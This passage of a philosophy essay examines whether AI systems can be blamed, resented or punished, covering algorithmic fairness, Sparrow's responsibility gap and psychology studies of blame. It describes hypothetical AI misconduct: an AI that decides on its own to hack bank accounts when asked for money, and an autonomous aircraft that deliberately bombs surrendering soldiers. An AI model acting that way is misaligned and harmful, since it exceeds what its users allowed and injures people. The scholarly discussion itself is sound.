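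If that is right, Ruth's daughter may be asking the wrong party. By the afternoon, a new instance might be running the robot, and it would know what happened at seven only from the log. It would be like a day nurse who reads the night nurse's notes and suggests why he let Ruth sleep. A hospital can answer for the night through the day nurse, because it keeps records and can change its rules. The daughter could likewise treat the whole robot, including its log and memory, as what answers to her, but its answer could be no more accurate or complete than the log.

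### Resentment and regard

Strawson called resentment, indignation and gratitude "reactive attitudes" because they respond to the good or ill will that people show. We excuse a stranger who steps on our foot after being pushed, because the step showed no ill will. With a toddler or someone with a severe delusion, we may stop seeing the person as a target of resentment altogether, and try to manage, treat or train them. Strawson called this the objective attitude. The corrections that Floridi and Sanders recommend for harmful programs, such as disconnecting or deleting them, also fit this attitude.

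One could defend resentment towards a machine by arguing that the machine can give people less regard than they deserve. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, develop a theory of fairness that helps to make this argument precise. They draw on Strawson's idea that resentment responds to a violated demand for goodwill, and on Gary Becker's work on discrimination in the labour market. In their theory, fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from one group relative to another, not on the outcomes for each group. The decision-maker's relative concern for the groups affects how bad it considers different mistakes, and so how much evidence it requires before deciding.

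Suppose a program decides whether to pay benefit claims. It assigns a loss *F* to paying a false claim and a loss *G* to refusing a genuine one. If the probability that a claim is genuine is *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F* from paying it and *pG* from refusing it. The program does better by paying if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *G*).

Suppose an artificial agent treats refusing a genuine claim as four times as bad when the claimant lives in the north of the city as when she lives in the south.

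| Claimant | *F* | *G* | Pays if *p* is above | Decision when *p* is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northerner | 1 | 4 | 20% | Pays |
| Southerner | 1 | 1 | 50% | Refuses |

The southerner has as much evidence in her favor as the northerner does, but the program refuses her because it gives her interests less weight. On this theory, the program would be unfair even if the two groups received the same amount of money overall.

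If resentment is fitting whenever a decision-maker shows someone too little regard, the southerner seems to have grounds for resenting the program. But if officials typed in the values of *G*, she should resent them instead, because the lack of regard is theirs. The case is harder if the program learned these values from past decisions and nobody noticed. Then its own priorities explain the refusal, and on the dispositional theory of desire it is less averse to refusing a genuine claim from her.

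Even so, the program may have no idea that a refusal leaves her unable to pay her rent. A demand for goodwill makes sense only if its recipient could recognise it as a demand. This is a reason to think accountability requires moral understanding as well as unequal concern. If Véliz is right, that understanding requires feeling.

People tend to be less angry about discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, according to the preprint *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They may be right that the algorithm has no ill will toward anyone, but they may also be overlooking the people who chose to use it.

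### Can anyone punish a machine?

Even if a machine could be a fitting target of resentment, it might not be possible to punish it. Sparrow argues that nothing we do to a machine counts as punishing it unless it can suffer. An army could dismantle a robot that had committed a war crime, but if the robot felt nothing, the army would only be disposing of equipment. A robot that could suffer would be a moral patient, which would remove much of the moral reason for sending it into battle to spare human soldiers.

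A critic could reply that punishment has aims besides making wrongdoers suffer. Imagine that the zombie nurse, who functions exactly like a human nurse but feels nothing, poisons a patient. Imprisoning her would protect other patients and deter other zombies, who avoid prison just as we do. But because she feels nothing, prison could not make her suffer, which is what a retributivist thinks she deserves.

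Many philosophers think that punishment must express condemnation as well as impose a hardship. The zombie would still know that the court was condemning what she did. An ordinary program cannot understand condemnation or mind being switched off. On a minimal theory of desire, one could argue that frustrating a more capable machine's aims is a hardship for it. Sparrow could answer that a frustrated aim is not suffering if nobody feels it. The disagreement would then be about whether something can be bad for a being that feels nothing.

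Accepting that a machine can be blameworthy does not commit anyone to punishing it. The blogger timfduffy thinks that language models can deserve blame but opposes using moral responsibility to justify rewarding or punishing them. timfduffy would rather have models that want to be good, because incentives work only as long as people control the models.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap for machines that learn. He says that the manufacturer or operator of such a machine cannot in principle predict its future behaviour, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it (quoted in Behdadi and Munthe, 2020, *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*).

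Sparrow gives the best-known example. An aircraft controlled by an AI system deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft has reasons for what it does. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wants to frighten other troops. If a human pilot had done this, he would immediately face war crimes charges.

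Sparrow considers holding the programmers, the officer who ordered the mission, or the aircraft itself responsible, and finds none of these options satisfactory. The more autonomous the aircraft is, the less fair it seems to blame the people who built it or sent it, and nobody can punish the aircraft. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Armies could avoid the problem for now by having a person approve each attack, but Sparrow expects faster battles to push them to give this up.

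Sparrow thinks responsibility matters for more than punishment. He thinks we treat enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and the reasons for it.

A minimal account could meet some of these concerns. If the aircraft has desires in the sense that Altehenger and colleagues defend, its decision was literally callous, and the families can fittingly condemn it for that. If the aircraft is also answerable in Tigard's sense, it can give them its reasons and respond to their objections. But these forms of responsibility would leave no one whom the families could fittingly resent or a court could punish, so the gap in accountability would remain unless a person filled it.

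Sparrow thinks nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. This seems too strong, even for people. Suppose a ward manager puts a nurse in charge of the morphine although she knows he is reckless, and he kills a patient. He acted freely, but she is also to blame, and his guilt does not reduce hers. Similarly, blaming an artificial system does not by itself excuse its makers.

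Sparrow could reply that the manager is to blame only for choosing the nurse, not for what the nurse did. Even if so, blame for that kind of choice may be reason enough to hold companies and commanders to account. A company may be at fault for releasing a system without testing it, and a commander for using a weapon without knowing how it would treat prisoners. Using an unpredictable machine can itself be wrong, though Matthias treats unpredictability as a reason to excuse the manufacturer or operator.

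A machine may still do something terrible even when everyone took proper care. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible for a death, but he objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible. Whether a particular weapon would do so depends partly on how well people can test and supervise it.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that someone could volunteer to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. The volunteer could explain what happened and compensate the families. But Behdadi and Munthe point out that if blame depends on desert, one agent cannot remove another's responsibility by accepting it. If the machine deserves no blame, it is still unclear why a volunteer who took every precaution would deserve punishment for what the machine did.

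### Whom to include in our practices

Behdadi and Munthe argue that philosophers use "moral agent" in so many senses that many apparent disagreements are not real ones, and that the debate gives little practical guidance. They propose asking instead how and to what extent people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency. One possible model is how we treat dogs trained for particular tasks. For very advanced machines, they suggest a comparison with children, whom we hold responsible for more as they grow up.

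Suppose a hospital's staff meet after every serious error to explain what they did. On this approach, the managers can consider including a care robot without first deciding whether it is conscious or a moral agent. They can ask whether including it would make patients safer and be fair to the staff.

The managers would still need to test whether the robot was fit to take part. The meeting makes patients safer only if the explanations are accurate and criticism affects what people do next. So the managers must find out whether the robot's explanations accurately describe what influenced it, and whether it can learn from objections. We had to ask some of the same questions about answerability.

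The managers cannot justify including the machine by the benefits alone. Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge that holding machines responsible because it benefits society raises the question of whether we should also hold infants responsible. They also describe a "demarcation problem", in which any criterion may either exclude some people who ought to be included or admit machines that do not belong.

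Their proposal is still useful, because different practices require different capacities. A robot that gives accurate reports and learns from objections might be fit to take part in the hospital meeting. A criminal trial requires a defendant who can understand the charge and, if Sparrow is right, suffer. So the managers could reasonably include the robot in the meeting and still deny that it could stand trial.

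Behdadi and Munthe argue that it is better to mistakenly treat something as a moral agent than to exclude a real one. This is good advice only if mistakenly including a machine does little harm. That mistake could do serious harm if people who blamed the machine then expected less of its makers and users.

### When people blame machines

Psychologists have studied whom people blame when an AI system causes harm. Their results can show what affects these judgements, but not who deserves the blame.

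Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a story in which somebody loses money in a bank hack. Participants rated separately how much the user and the AI system were to blame, from 0 to 100. In the first study, the user only asked the AI to make money, and the AI decided to hack bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average of 78 and the user 45, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (*d*z = 0.66).

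Two further studies, with about 160 participants each, varied who made the decisions and who did the hacking.

| What happens | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 47 | 87 |
| The human asks the AI for money, and it decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells the human to hack accounts, and he does | 57 | 87 |
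| The AI asks the human for money, and he decides to hack | 26 | 94 |

Participants cared about who chose to do the hacking, but they also judged people more harshly than machines. A human who decided to hack received 94, whereas an AI that made the same decision received 74. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a similar result from Stuart and Kneer, in which a human, a corporation or a robot chose a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. People blamed the robot, but less than the human or the corporation.

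In another of Carro and Lagnado's studies, the story included a developer who had neglected safety. This reduced the blame for the user but had little effect on that for the AI. They also described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different.

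Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people blame an AI more if they think it has a mind. In the first study, 180 participants read about incidents such as photo software labelling African Americans as gorillas, then divided responsibility among four parties. They gave an average of 40 per cent to the programmer, 35 to the company, 17 to the government and 8 to the AI. The AI's share was about 4 percentage points higher for each additional point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale (*f*² = 0.12, close to a medium effect). Seeing the AI as capable of feeling predicted blame more strongly than seeing it as capable of planning.

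In a study with 163 participants, Joo then changed how the story presented the AI. Some participants read about an AI called Tay, a tall thirty-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. They rated its fault at 3.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.4 for an AI without this description (*f*² = 0.03, a small effect). They did not blame the people involved any less.

In a third study, 101 participants again had to assign shares of responsibility that added up to 100 per cent. Giving the AI a name and human-like qualities raised its share from 6 to 10 per cent (*d* = 0.35) and lowered the company's from 29 to 23 per cent (*d* = −0.34). This is weak evidence that companies benefit, because both results only just passed a one-tailed test of significance. The new description also said that the AI could make intentional decisions, which may be a good reason to blame it more. The second study is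 better evidence that irrelevant details can influence people, because Tay's dog and taste for hiking are not good reasons to blame it more.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found a much weaker connection between blame and perceived mind. They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault in two cases involving generative AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks for both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. Jurors who gave the AI more of the fault were only slightly more likely to attribute planning and self-control (ρ = 0.12) or pain and pleasure (ρ = 0.11) to AI systems, and both results were compatible with no connection. However, the questions about minds concerned the AI systems jurors used every day, whereas Joo asked about the AI in the story.

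Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript reassigned the AI's 15 per cent in different ways.

| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
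| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first of these jurors assigned the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. The next kept the other shares roughly in proportion. The last reduced the company's share and assigned much more to the victim and the user.

Across the study, 97 judgements had blamed the AI. When jurors divided the fault again without it, the victim or the user received some of its share in 71 of them. Scaling up everyone's share in proportion would explain many of these changes, but in 26 of 95 judgements the victim or the user received more than a proportional share. Some jurors might have changed their answers the second time even with the AI still included, and the study had no comparison group to test this.

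Such changes can be expensive for victims. Where the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $90,000 if she were 10 per cent at fault, but only $75,000 under the last juror's second answer.
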